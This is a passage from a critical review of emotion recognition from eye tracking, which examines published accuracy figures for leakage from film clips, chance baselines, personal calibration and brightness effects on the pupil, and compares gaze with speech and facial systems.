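Older experiments with films got much better results from the eyes. *Multi-Modal Emotion Recognition in Response to Videos* (Soleymani, Pantic and Pun, 2012) analysed recordings of 24 people who had watched 20 clips, ranging from horror films to weather forecasts. With three classes each for arousal and valence, eye data alone reached 71.1% accuracy for arousal and 66.6% for valence. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, reached 62.1% and 50.5% on its own. Combining the two gave the best accuracies, 76.4% and 68.5%.

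The inputs labeled "eye gaze" in the results table are pupil size, blinks, time with the eyes closed, and the distance between the eyes and the tracker, which shows whether a viewer is leaning in. Soleymani and colleagues left out where people looked because it depends so heavily on what is on the screen, so the inputs contain no gaze in this report's sense.

The test was subject-independent, but it used one correct answer per clip, whatever each viewer felt. Other people had rated the clips online before the experiment, with an average of about ten ratings per clip, and the median rating became the correct answer for all 24 viewers. A model that could identify the clip would therefore be right every time. The viewers' ratings of their own arousal matched these answers only 55.7% of the time, so the eye data predicted a clip's label better than their ratings did. This method suited the research,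 which aimed to tag videos with the emotion that most viewers would feel, but the resulting accuracy is a weak basis for saying what a particular viewer feels.

Soleymani and colleagues did try to remove the most obvious leak, the effect of brightness on the pupil. They treated the pupil recordings for a clip, Y, as a sum of three parts:

Y = X + Z + E

where X is the response to light, Z the response to emotion and attention, and E the measurement noise. They took the pattern that the viewers' pupils had most in common during a clip as an estimate of X, and subtracted it. On average this pattern accounted for more than half of the variation. The method is sensible but imperfect. If a murder on the screen widened everyone's pupils at the same moment, some of that emotional response would be lost too. And it does nothing about blinks, which may also follow the action on the screen.

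Some of what remained does look like emotion. Viewers kept their eyes closed for longer during unpleasant clips, as people do when they can't bear to look. But the experiment can't show whether the model detected emotion or only recognized the clips. Three of the four calm clips were weather forecasts, so a model that could detect when someone was watching a weather forecast would find most of the calm cases. Chance was also a little higher than the 33.3% that Soleymani and colleagues give, because the most common class contained about 40% of the cases for arousal and about 35% for valence.

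A companion paper, *A Multimodal Database for Affect Recognition and Implicit Tagging*, used 27 people from the same set of recordings. This time Soleymani, Lichtenauer and colleagues included where people looked, and they took the labels from the emotion word each viewer chose. These labels are better because two viewers of the same clip could have different ones. Eye data again did better than EEG and the sensors for heart, skin, breathing and temperature. The paper's explanation is that "eye gaze is more correlated with the shown content" and that similar images induce similar emotions, which is very nearly a description of stimulus leakage.

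*Eye-Tracking Analysis for Emotion Recognition* (Tarnowski, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2020) reports a higher accuracy of 80% on three classes, also from a leave-one-subject-out test. This is better than the four earlier results it lists from people watching films, which range from 58.9% to 77.8%. Thirty male students took part, but the analysis covers 25 because the tracker lost too much data from the other five. The model's 18 features cover pupil size as well as fixations and saccades, so this is not a score for gaze alone either.

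The students watched 21 clips, but Tarnowski and colleagues used only six of them to test the model, two for each class:

- pleasant and highly arousing: two clips of women dancing to rhythmic music
- neutral and calm: a motorway seen from above, and a weather forecast
- unpleasant and highly arousing: violence against a woman, and the amputation of a finger.

Each class had two clips, so the model could have identified the class from anything those clips had in common, rather than from the emotion. For example, dancers move across the screen much more than a weather presenter does. That movement alone could explain why average saccade size was one of the two features that differed most clearly between the classes. Since each student watched all six clips, the training data included 24 other people's gaze on every clip in the test.

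The other feature was average pupil size, and here the pattern is odd. On a scale where each student's own average is 0, pupils averaged 0.85 for the dancing clips, −0.74 for the neutral clips and −0.43 for the violent ones. If pupil size followed arousal, as Bradley and colleagues found with matched pictures, the violent clips should have come out near the dancing clips. They came out near the weather forecast. Perhaps the dancers really did arouse these young men more than an amputation did. It is also possible that some effect of brightness remained. Tarnowski and colleagues fitted a straight line for each student,

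estimated pupil size = b₀ + b₁ × brightness of the frame

and kept the difference between the measured and estimated sizes. But a pupil takes time to react to light, and the brightness of a whole frame is not the brightness of the spot a person is looking at, so a straight line can't remove the whole effect.

These tests are also not fully subject-independent, because both groups rescaled each person's features using that person's own recordings from the whole experiment. The first group, for example, set the person's lowest value of a feature to 0 and the highest to 1. This needs no emotion labels, but it does need a recording of the person in a range of emotional states. As Soleymani and colleagues say, a real system would have to record a new user for a few minutes first. An assistant that first met the man while he was upset about his rent would have no record of how his eyes look when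 he is calm.

Researchers have since published reusable recordings, including eSEE-d (2023), which has eye-tracking data from 48 people who watched emotional videos. Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025) write in *egoEMOTION* that it was the only public dataset for emotion recognition with mobile eye tracking before theirs. They note that its participants used a chin rest and answered questions about only four emotions, which limits how far a score on it applies to ordinary life. Anyone quoting an accuracy from eSEE-d should also say whether the model was tested on new videos or only on new people.

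### Very small movements and personal calibration

*An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent accuracy figures, from a system called EmoGaze that runs on the team's own smart glasses. Two infrared cameras film the eyes 500 times a second, far faster than a webcam or the headsets described earlier. Sixty people aged 18 to 73 watched emotional film clips while seated, then read news articles and watched short videos on a phone. After each item, they filled in a questionnaire about their own feelings. EmoGaze sorted each second of data into joy, pleasure, anger or sadness, with the questionnaires providing the correct labels.

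| Model | F1, four classes |
|---|---|
| Usual eye features (fixations, saccades, blinks, pupil size) | 62.1% |
| Neural network given raw gaze coordinates and speed | 68.4% |
| EmoGaze, using very small movements | 75.5% |
| EmoGaze after personal calibration | 83.6% |

Guessing would get at most about 25%, so all four scores are far above chance. The 75.5% also comes from gaze alone, unlike the film results above. EmoGaze uses only movements within a fixation: microsaccades, slow drift, and a fast, tiny tremor. Shen and colleagues tested the model on one person at a time, without using that person's data to train it or choose its settings. As reported, this is the best evidence so far that gaze alone reveals emotion.

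There are several reasons to be cautious about the reported accuracy. One is that the glasses may not have measured eye movements correctly, since there is a dispute over whether video trackers get the size of such movements right. Shen and colleagues pointed their cameras at a motionless artificial eye and found much less noise than the signal they recorded from people. This shows that the signal isn't camera noise, but some of it may still have come from the glasses shaking on the wearer's face.

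The contributions of the three movements are also strange. Microsaccades alone scored 47.3%, drift 45.0% and tremor 41.1%. Pairs scored between 51.9% and 57.3%, still below the usual eye features. All three together scored 75.5%, at least 18 points above any pair. Shen and colleagues interpret this as synergy, meaning that the three movements only make sense together. That is possible, but such a jump is unusual, and another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

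Leakage could also inflate the reported accuracy. Shen and colleagues describe holding out people, but not clips or articles. Even tiny eye movements could show what someone is watching, because EmoGaze counts any movement slower than 40 cycles a second as drift, which could include the eyes smoothly following something across the screen. The cameras also record each second of a clip under the same conditions, and each second carries the same label, so a model has many chances to learn to recognize a clip from the eyes.

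The choice of test data probably also raised the reported accuracy. Participants reported their emotion both on rating scales and by picking one of the four words, and Shen and colleagues discarded every sample where the two disagreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but real users often have mixed feelings, and EmoGaze would have to classify those moments too. The system was also more accurate for people with acting experience, which 40 of the 60 participants had but most users don't.

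Personal calibration accounts for the last step, from 75.5% to 83.6%. It means adjusting a general model with a little labelled data from the person it will watch. People do differ in how their eyes behave, so some gain is to be expected. Shen and colleagues tried different amounts:

| Share of the person's data used for calibration | F1 | Average number of one-second samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 0 |
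| 1% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 81.4% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 84.2% | 9.1 |

The last column follows from Shen and colleagues' figure of about 45.3 one-second samples per person. One percent of that is less than half a sample, yet they report a gain of 2.3 points from it. They may have rounded up to one sample per person, but the paper would need to explain this before anyone could use the 2.3-point figure. At 10%, the model gets about one second of each emotion and gains 8.1 points.

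Such a large gain from so little data is easier to explain if the calibration and test samples came from the same clips. Suppose the model is calibrated on the twelfth second of a sad clip, labelled "sadness", and then has to classify the thirteenth. The lighting, the position of the glasses and the picture on the screen have hardly changed, so the model can match the two seconds without detecting any sign of sadness. Shen and colleagues don't say that they used different clips for calibration and testing. A convincing test would calibrate the system on some clips and test it on different ones on another day.

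A vendor who quotes a score after calibration should also say how users would provide the labels. Shen and colleagues suggest occasional questions on the user's phone and estimate that this takes less than a minute. But to calibrate all four classes, the man would have to report joy, pleasure, anger and sadness while feeling each one, which could take days.

### Gaze against other sensors

Jammot and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they report gaze separately from the other eye signals. Their 43 participants wore Meta's Project Aria research glasses, which film the eyes at 90 frames a second. The participants watched nine clips and then did seven activities: playing Flappy Bird, eating nasty jelly beans, playing Jenga, painting, writing a letter to someone they had lost, playing a horror game, and trading jokes with the experimenter. Other sensors recorded heart activity,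 skin conductance and breathing.

After each clip or activity, participants rated their own arousal and valence, and Jammot and colleagues split these ratings into low and high. Participants also divided 100% among eight emotions and neutral, and the option with the largest share became the label for a nine-class test. All tests were leave-one-subject-out. The scores for clips and activities together were as follows.

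| Input (F1) | Arousal, low or high | Valence, low or high | Nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Pupil size | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Blinks | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Head motion | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Heart, skin and breathing together | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| All signals from the glasses | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Random guessing | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

Gaze scores as high on arousal as all the signals from the glasses combined, but every input scores about equally well. In the seven activities taken alone, every sensor scored exactly 0.83 on arousal, with the same standard deviation between people (0.16). Sensors as different as a chest belt and an eye camera would be unlikely to match so exactly if each had detected differences in arousal. The models probably all learned to predict "high" every time. If the scores are F1 for the high class, this would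 give 0.83 when about 71% of the cases were high. Participants did report consistently high arousal across the tasks.

The valence results have the same problem and are not good evidence that gaze reveals valence. With two classes, blind guessing can't get a macro F1 above 0.5. Jammot and colleagues report random scores of 0.64 and 0.55, so they must have used another kind of F1, probably the F1 for the high class. Always answering "high" would then score 0.67 if half the cases were high. Gaze scored 0.63, the lowest of any single sensor. In the activities alone, gaze scored 0.66, pupil size scored 0.72, and the heart, skin and breathing sensors together scored 0.68.

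The nine-class result is more encouraging. Gaze scored 0.25, more than double the score for random guessing and slightly above the score for the heart, skin and breathing sensors combined. For the activities alone, the paper reports an average of 0.12 for gaze, but this looks like a mistake, because the nine scores behind it average 0.23. So gaze does help to tell these situations apart.

It is unclear whether the models detect emotion, because head motion outperformed every eye signal. People move their heads differently when playing Jenga than when writing a letter, and everyone did the same seven activities, so a model could recognise the activity and give the emotion that usually goes with it. Jammot and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that head motion worked better for the clips, which everyone just sat and watched, than for the activities.

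Their reply doesn't address a simpler clue, the length of each recording. For gaze, pupil size and head motion, the model's inputs included the sum of all the values in a recording, which grows with the recording's length. The amusing clip lasted 72 seconds, and the other eight lasted 40 to 46. The jelly beans took two minutes and the horror game took six. The head motion sum would track length especially closely, because a motion sensor also registers gravity. Unless Jammot and colleagues removed gravity from the data, that sum would be nearly proportional to the recording's length. They could easily check for this by leaving out the sums, or by training a model on recording length alone.

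### The scores side by side

In the table below, "same clips" means that the model could learn from other people's reactions to the clips or activities in the test, or that the researchers do not say they ruled this out. For accuracy, chance is the share of the most common class, and for macro F1 it is the highest expected score from blind guessing. For the two-class results from Jammot and colleagues, the table instead gives their own random baseline.

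| Study | Signals | Labels | Test | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soleymani and colleagues, 24 people | pupil size, blinks, distance from screen; no gaze | other people's ratings of each clip | new people, same clips | 40% arousal, 35% valence | 71.1% arousal, 66.6% valence |
| Tarnowski and colleagues, 25 people analysed | fixations, saccades, pupil size | one class per clip, from viewers' ratings | new people, same clips | 33% | 80% |
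| Seikavandi and colleagues, 73 people | gaze, pupil size | viewers' ratings, felt and perceived | not strictly subject-independent, same clips | 0.33 | 0.28–0.36 |
| The same, best result | gaze, pupil size, room readings, personality, clip label | perceived valence | not strictly subject-independent, same clips | 0.33 (clip label alone: 0.73) | 0.77 |
| Shen and colleagues, 60 people | fixations, saccades, blinks, pupil size | felt emotion, unclear cases removed | new people, same clips | 25% | 62.1% |
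| The same | very small movements | as above | new people, same clips | 25% | 75.5% |
| The same, after personal calibration | very small movements | as above | some data from the test person, same clips | 25% | 83.6% |
| Jammot and colleagues, 43 people | gaze alone | felt arousal and valence, low or high | new people, same clips and activities | 0.64 arousal, 0.55 valence; probably more by always answering "high" | 0.78 arousal, 0.63 valence |
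| The same | gaze alone | strongest felt emotion, nine classes | new people, same clips and activities | 0.11 | 0.25 |

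## Compare gaze with speech and the face

The best correlation that GLASS reached from eye movements, 0.297, can't be compared with the 0.642 that the winner of a 2025 speech contest reached for valence. GLASS analysed elderly people talking about Auschwitz and took its labels from speech models, while the contest used podcasts labelled by human listeners. The measures also differ, since 0.297 is a plain correlation and 0.642 is a concordance correlation.

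Any one of these differences can change a score a lot. People who show their feelings openly are easier to estimate than people who don't, whichever sensor is used. When raters disagree about a recording, the labels contain errors that no system can predict, and every score drops. As for the metric, suppose a system's estimates have an r of 0.315 and the right average, but vary only an eighth as much as the labels. Then

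CCC = 2 × 0.315 × 0.125 ÷ (1 + 0.125²) = 0.08

so the same estimates score either 0.315 or 0.08.

A fair comparison therefore needs the same people, the same labels and the same metric. Jonny O'Dwyer, Niall Murray and Ronan Flynn, at Athlone Institute of Technology in Ireland, made several such comparisons between 2017 and 2019. Their results are dated, because speech software has improved a great deal since, but their studies are still among the most direct comparisons of eyes and voice.

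### Eyes and voice in the same recordings

The first comparison used recordings from AVEC 2014, a contest on recognising emotion and depression. People answered a computer's emotionally provocative questions in German, and observers rated their valence and arousal throughout. *Continuous Affect Prediction using Eye Gaze* (O'Dwyer, Flynn and Murray, 2018) compared 31 eye features taken from the video with 2,268 speech features supplied with the data. Predictions from the eye features correlated with the valence ratings about as well as predictions from speech did (r = 0.315 and 0.308), but less well with the arousal ratings (r = 0.329 and 0.512).

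The eyes and speech can fairly be called tied for valence. O'Dwyer and colleagues describe the eyes as better, but the difference is only 0.007 and the paper gives no margin of error. Speech was clearly better for arousal, accounting for about 26% of the variation in the labels, against 11% for the eyes.

Three of the 31 features describe eye closure and two describe how the person moves towards the screen, so the set is also not quite gaze alone. Variation in eye closure correlated best with arousal (0.23), and the best gaze feature was the average height of the gaze (−0.15). Gaze features correlated best with valence, though the strongest reached only −0.10. The arousal score may therefore depend a good deal on eye closure, while the valence score probably depends more on gaze.

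The second set of recordings, RECOLA, shows pairs of people working together on a task in French over a computer link. *Affective computing using speech and eye gaze* (O'Dwyer, Murray and Flynn, 2018) gave the same 31 features to a neural network. *Eye-based Continuous Affect Prediction* (O'Dwyer, Murray and Flynn, 2019) tried 292 features: 69 for gaze, 209 for pupil size and 14 for blinks and eyelid closure.

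| Recordings and metric | Input | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVEC 2014, r | 31 eye features | 0.315 | 0.329 |
| | Speech | 0.308 | 0.512 |
| RECOLA, CCC (2018 paper) | The same 31 eye features | −0.001 | 0.268 |
| | Speech | 0.255 | 0.735 |
| | Both | 0.277 | 0.754 |
| RECOLA, CCC (2019 paper) | Eye signals, from the larger set | 0.08 | 0.326 |
| | Speech | 0.103 | 0.675 |
| | Both | 0.059 | 0.737 |

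In both RECOLA experiments, the eyes gave some indication of arousal and almost none of valence. O'Dwyer and colleagues conclude in their 2019 paper that eye signals from video appear unsuitable for predicting valence, with or without speech.

Even the arousal score of 0.326 is probably too high. O'Dwyer and colleagues split RECOLA's 23 usable participants into eight for training, eight for validation and seven for the final test. The 0.326 comes from the eight validation participants, whose data the researchers also used to choose between versions of the model. With all 292 features, the score was 0.106, and keeping only the more informative features raised it to 0.188. The researchers then tried 23 different delays, because raters take a few seconds to react to what they see, and the best delay raised the score to 0.326. That delay was 4.4 seconds, the longest they tried, whereas they had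 chosen 2.76 seconds for arousal in their earlier RECOLA experiment. With only eight people, some of the improvement may be luck.

Direct gaze also had to be recorded by a person, who looked at cropped pictures of each face and judged whether the speaker was looking at their partner. The feature selection kept all four features based on these judgements, for both arousal and valence. A product would have to make these judgements automatically, so the published score doesn't show how well it would perform.

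The 2019 comparison put speech at a disadvantage because O'Dwyer and colleagues applied the delay that suited the eyes to the speech features too, which they list among the study's limitations. The comparison may therefore overstate what the eyes add. Adding eye signals to speech raised the arousal score from 0.675 to 0.737. In the 2018 paper, with a delay chosen for speech and gaze together, speech alone had already reached 0.735, and adding gaze raised the score by only 0.019.

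The 2019 paper also reports a CCC of 0.72 for arousal on the seven people in the final test. This is a better kind of evidence, but the score is for speech and eye signals combined. Neither was tested alone on those seven people, so we can't tell from it how much the eyes contributed.

### Why the valence results disagree

Gaze scored 0.315 for valence on AVEC but −0.001 on RECOLA, so a vendor could quote one result as proof that gaze reveals valence and a critic could quote the other as proof that it doesn't. The difference in metrics can't fully explain the gap. CCC always has the same sign as r, so RECOLA's CCC of −0.001 means that the plain correlation wasn't positive either.

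Both experiments used the same 31 features, so the features can't explain the difference in their results. The 2018 paper lists two earlier systems that combined several kinds of signal and reached valence scores of 0.609 and 0.687 on RECOLA, so those recordings did contain information about valence that the gaze features didn't capture.

The most likely reason is that the situations differed. In AVEC, people answered questions meant to stir up emotion, while in RECOLA they worked on a task with a partner. People doing that look at the task, check their partner's reaction and look away to think, whether or not things are going pleasantly. The man with the rent arrears is in a mix of the two. Reading and writing direct most of his eye movements, but the assistant occasionally asks him something painful.

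Choices in the analysis probably raised the AVEC score too. O'Dwyer and colleagues removed every moment with a valence of exactly 0 from the training data because this improved the predictions. They also chose one of the model's settings by running a series of tests and keeping the setting that performed best, but they didn't say which recordings they used. If they used the test recordings, the scores for both eyes and speech are too high.

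O'Dwyer and colleagues also trained their combined speech and gaze system on one set of recordings and tested it on the other. When trained on RECOLA and tested on AVEC, it reached a CCC of 0.263 for arousal and 0.097 for valence. When trained on AVEC and tested on RECOLA, it reached 0.363 for arousal and −0.081 for valence. Some of what the system learned about arousal carried over to new people, another language and another task, but what it learned about valence did not. A vendor with evidence from only one situation should have to show test results from the situation where customers will use the product.

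### How well human raters agree

In the 2019 paper, O'Dwyer and colleagues compared the RECOLA raters with one another on the training recordings and found an average CCC of 0.341 for arousal and 0.383 for valence. For arousal, eye signals alone scored 0.326, close to the agreement between raters, and speech with eye signals scored 0.72, more than double it.

The human figure for arousal compares one rater with another, and both make mistakes. The reference scores used to test a system usually combine several raters' scores, which cancels out many of the individual mistakes and makes the combined score easier to match. The two figures therefore don't show that the system reads arousal twice as well as people do.

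A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose all raters are equally good, make independent errors and correlate with one another at ρ. One rater's correlation with the average of k others is then

ρ × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.341 and five other raters, this comes to about 0.50 for one rater's agreement with the group, compared with 0.34 for agreement with a single colleague. A system that perfectly followed whatever six such raters had in common would reach 0.87 against their average. The 0.72 is a good result on that scale, but the human figure to compare it with is nearer 0.50 than 0.34. The eyes' 0.326 is well below both 0.50 and the speech result.

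O'Dwyer and colleagues point out another problem with the eyes-only comparison. The raters could see and hear everything, while the model used only eye data but had the advantage of being tuned on the people in the test.

The raters agreed slightly better on valence than on arousal, yet both the eyes and the voice predicted valence much less well. People evidently judge it from other cues, such as smiles and the words themselves.

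### What gaze adds to a face or a voice

A product with a camera would rarely rely on the eyes alone, so a reviewer may care more about how much worse it would perform without gaze. Researchers measure this with an ablation, in which they remove one input and test the system again. Gaze has less to add when the system already uses the face, because a picture of the whole face includes the eyes. A separate gaze feature can help only if it provides information that the face model hasn't extracted.

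*Gaze-enhanced Crossmodal Embeddings for Emotion Recognition* (Abdou, Sood and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on 567 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Five online workers had labelled each clip of about eight seconds with one of six emotions or neutral. The system learned from sound and video together but could then work with either one alone, so gaze could help the voice model only during training.

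Without gaze, the system's micro F1 score was 43.5 on video and 42.9 on sound. The best versions with gaze scored 45.0 and 43.4. Because each clip has one label, micro F1 is the same as accuracy. Always answering "happy" would have scored 33.5. On the 617 test clips, adding gaze produced about nine more correct answers on video and three more on sound.

Abdou and colleagues tried three ways of adding gaze. All three improved results on video, but two made the sound model slightly worse. On video, gaze raised the scores for neutral, happy and sad clips and lowered them for anger (from 32.5 to 29.2) and disgust (from 11.6 to 4.7). Fear and surprise scored 0 with or without gaze. The macro F1, which weights every emotion equally, works out to 24.6 with gaze and 24.9 without, so the overall gain comes from the common emotions.

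These are also validation scores, and "gaze" here includes pupil size and blinks. A second set of features, without blinks, did almost as well on video (44.8), so the gain doesn't seem to depend on blinking. More seriously, the test was not subject-independent. *audEERING's approach to the One-Minute-Gradual Emotion Challenge* (2018), by a team that entered the original contest, reports that many speakers and videos appear in more than one part of the One-Minute Gradual Emotion dataset. Like GLASS, the model may have scored well partly by recognising people.

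The EMER dataset allows a more direct test because it has labels for both felt and displayed emotion. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Smile upon the Face but Sadness in the Eyes*, showed 121 people emotional clips from a set of 28 while an eye tracker and a camera recorded them. Viewers reported what they felt. Labels for displayed emotion came from face-reading software when it agreed with the viewer's report. When it didn't, the labelling involved four experts. The paper's title argues that people can fake a smile but their eyes will still show what they feel.

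The table gives the average share of each emotion that the system found, over seven classes. Guessing would get about 14%.

| Input | Felt emotion | Displayed emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Eye movements, including pupil size | 26.1% | 19.0% |
| Maps of where people looked in the clip | 27.2% | 22.7% |
| Face and eye movements | 27.0% | 32.3% |
| All three | 28.2% | 33.0% |

Eye signals worked about as well as the face for recognizing felt emotion, which is the best evidence in this section for taking them seriously. This fits the idea that faces are a poor guide to feelings people keep to themselves. But adding eye signals helped more with displayed emotion (5.8 points) than with felt emotion (1.8 points), the opposite of what we would expect if the eyes revealed what the face hides. Even with everything included, the system's accuracy on felt emotion was only 33.9%.

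Stimulus leakage is a risk here too. The heat maps are laid over the clip, so they contain the picture the person was watching, and each clip was chosen to produce a particular emotion. Liu and colleagues divided the 1,303 recordings into training and test data, but they don't say whether the same people or clips appear in both. The maps scored highest of the three single inputs on felt emotion, as you would expect if the model had learned something about the clips.

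Gaze may be worth more where the other signals are weak. Abdou and colleagues cite an experiment with people playing games in which gaze helped more than speech. An assistant that watches the man type his letter has his words but can't use his voice. To judge a combined product, a reviewer should ask for its score on new people with and without gaze, and for the plain difference between the two, because a percentage can make a small gain look large. The 2018 RECOLA paper gives the benefit of gaze for valence as 6.13%, a rise from 0.261 to 0.277. With another type of network, adding gaze lowered the score from 0.261 to 0.213.

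### Current scores for speech and faces

Public contests give a good idea of how far speech and face systems have advanced. But the contests use different recordings from any of the gaze studies, so their scores can't tell us how far ahead of gaze these systems are.

For speech, the main recent contest was held at the 2025 Interspeech conference. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), who organised it, report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that 93 research teams took part and the test was subject-independent. The clips came from podcasts, and at least five listeners rated each one.

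*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the part of the challenge on valence and arousal, with a CCC of 0.642 for valence and 0.683 for arousal. These scores are close, whereas in the RECOLA experiments speech did far worse on valence than on arousal. The earlier tie between gaze and speech on valence is therefore less impressive, because speech predicted valence poorly at the time.

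Part of the improvement comes from the words, because the winning system used text as well as sound. In one of the team's comparisons, adding text raised the score for valence from 0.700 to 0.733 and the score for arousal from 0.653 to 0.669. A vendor's "voice" score may therefore depend on both what people say and how they say it.

The test was somewhat easier than ordinary speech because it left out clips whose emotion the listeners couldn't agree on. Such clips made up 19% of the training data. The test also had 400 clips of each of eight emotions, so only one in eight was neutral, compared with about one in three in the training data. Like the extra extreme cases in the GLASS data, this mix probably raised the scores.

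The contest also gives a reason to distrust validation scores. One of the team's models averaged 0.659 across valence, arousal and dominance on the validation data, but only 0.568 on the hidden test data. That drop happened even with thousands of validation clips, so the 0.326 for eye signals, which was selected using data from eight people, could drop more.

*Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) later reported similar results on other recordings, with CCCs of up to 0.57 for valence and 0.67 for arousal.

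For faces, the usual benchmark is a contest series called Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW). Its valence and arousal task uses Aff-Wild2, a collection of YouTube videos. *United we stand, Divided we fall* (2025), an entry for the 8th edition, reports 594 videos of 584 people and notes that no one appears in both the training and test sets. The final score is the average of the CCCs for valence and arousal, according to *Interactive Multimodal Fusion with Temporal Modeling* (2025).

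The 10th ABAW Competition was part of CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026, and Pedersoli, Bacon and colleagues (2026) give an overview of it. A team from St. Petersburg won on valence and arousal, according to the Speech and Multimodal Interfaces Laboratory's *First place in the 10th ABAW Competition at CVPR 2026*. *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition* (Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's scores with different inputs, which allows a like-for-like comparison of face and voice.

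| Input (CCC) | Valence, validation | Arousal, validation | Average, hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.587 | 0.651 | 0.54 |
| Voice | 0.342 | 0.464 | not given |
| Face and voice | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.58 |
| Face, voice and a model that describes behaviour | 0.608 | 0.707 | 0.62 |

The face did much better than the voice here, but the sound in these videos is often noisy, and many stretches contain no speech. Ryumina and colleagues also removed wrongly tracked faces by hand, which a product couldn't do for every user. Another entry, *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026), reports 0.510 for valence and 0.615 for arousal, mainly from the face. It notes that an audio-only system had a negative CCC for valence, but the winning team's voice model reached 0.342 on videos from the same collection, so the choice of model can evidently matter as much as the choice of signal.

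*HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* (Bakin and Savchenko, 2026) continues the series with a July entry that estimates valence, arousal, expressions and facial movements together.

The labels in these contests record perceived emotion, so a high score doesn't mean that a system can detect what people feel. The podcast labels record what listeners heard in a voice. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that annotators assigned the Aff-Wild2 labels from the behaviour they could see in the face, which may differ from the person's underlying state. Several of the gaze experiments, including those by Shen and by Jammot, tried to predict felt emotion, which may well be harder. Whether faces show felt emotion at all is a separate dispute.

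This recent work makes little use of gaze. In *OpenAHBU*, Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) present a free toolkit, dated November 2026, that estimates valence, arousal, pain and depression from video of the face. They left out gaze, grouping it with age, head position and other measurements they consider to have no established link to emotion. They did not base this design choice on a test. A vendor who disagrees could run a gaze-only model on Aff-Wild2, where the faces, labels and metric are the same for everyone, and publish the score.

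## Test where the inference fails

An average score doesn't show when a system will be wrong. Many errors have ordinary causes, such as a dim screen, a hard sum, a page with the important line at the bottom, or a user unlike the people in the training data. An auditor can vary each of these while keeping the emotional content the same. If the emotion estimate changes, the system is responding to something other than emotion.

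### Light

The pupil responds much more strongly to light than to emotion. Two experiments compared these responses using sounds, which can stir up feelings without changing the screen's brightness. In *Background luminance effects on pupil size associated with emotion and saccade preparation*, Cherng, Baird and colleagues (2020) tested 23 people looking at a background of 2 or 16 candelas per square metre (cd/m², a measure of how much light a surface gives off). In *The effects of emotional arousal on pupil size depend on luminance*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2024) played unpleasant and neutral sounds to 28 people at ten brightness levels from 0.92 to 233 cd/m², and ran a similar experiment with small grey pictures. In an earlier paper, *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance*, Pan, Klímová and colleagues (2022) gave 19 people easy and hard sums at the same ten levels.

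| What changed | Average widening of the pupil | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Background from 16 to 2 cd/m² | 0.76 mm | Cherng and colleagues |
| Screen from brightest to dimmest | up to about 3 mm | Pan and colleagues (2024) |
| High-arousal instead of low-arousal sounds | 0.06–0.07 mm | Cherng and colleagues |
| Unpleasant instead of neutral sounds | 0.08 mm | Pan and colleagues (2024) |
| Unpleasant instead of neutral grey pictures | 0.03 mm | Pan and colleagues (2024) |
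| Hard instead of easy sums, on the dimmest screens | 0.21 mm | Pan and colleagues (2022) |

In the first experiment, brightness changed pupil size about 12 times as much as arousal did. Going from 2 to 16 cd/m² is three doublings, and each doubling narrowed the pupil by about 0.25 mm. At that rate, a screen only 16% dimmer would widen the pupil as much as a switch from calm sounds to exciting ones. Opening a window with a dark background could easily dim the screen that much.

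A common remedy is to measure the change in pupil size from a baseline taken a moment earlier. Cherng and colleagues did this, but it only partly helped. Low-arousal sounds widened the pupil by 0.40 mm on the darker background, while high-arousal sounds widened it by only 0.33 mm on the brighter one. A system with one fixed threshold would therefore rate the person hearing the low-arousal sounds as more aroused.

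Bright screens can cause the opposite error. In the experiment with ten brightness levels, unpleasant sounds reliably widened the pupil at only three, all below 11 cd/m². A white page on a laptop often gives off 100 cd/m² or more, where the system might miss a strong feeling because the pupil hardly responds. However, *Impact of light on task-evoked pupil responses during cognitive tasks* reports that brighter light strengthened the pupil's response to sounds in 14 or 15 people. An auditor should therefore test several brightness levels rather than assume which error a bright screen will cause.

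This kind of error can look like a sensible result in a system's output. Lee and colleagues showed 30 students one video for each of six emotions. Pupils were widest during a film about zombies in an old castle and narrowest during a series of magic tricks, and a model using pupil size distinguished fear, anger and surprise with up to 76% accuracy. Their methods describe no correction for brightness, so the model may have detected the darkness of the horror film rather than the students' emotions.

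Kim, Murch and colleagues (2022), in *Do pupillary responses during authentic slot machine use reflect arousal*, offer a good way to check whether a system is responding to emotion or to light. They recorded 53 gamblers on a real slot machine, whose pupils widened about 3% more for bonus rounds than for losses. The screen's brightness also jumped during bonus rounds, but it was barely changing when the pupils widened, which is some evidence for arousal. The researchers then showed 12 other people scrambled pictures of the game and found that even a brightness change the size of an ordinary win's affected pupil size. An auditor can do the same with any emotional clip by scrambling each frame to remove the story while preserving the brightness. If the system still reports the emotion, it is probably responding to the light.

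### How well brightness correction works

The best laboratory result comes from Pansara, Navyte and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Emotional Arousal through Pupillary Response*. Each participant first looked at plain coloured screens for under two minutes, which showed how that person's pupils responded to that monitor. The researchers then predicted the pupil's response to the brightness of each video clip and subtracted it:

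pupil change due to arousal = measured size − size predicted from brightness

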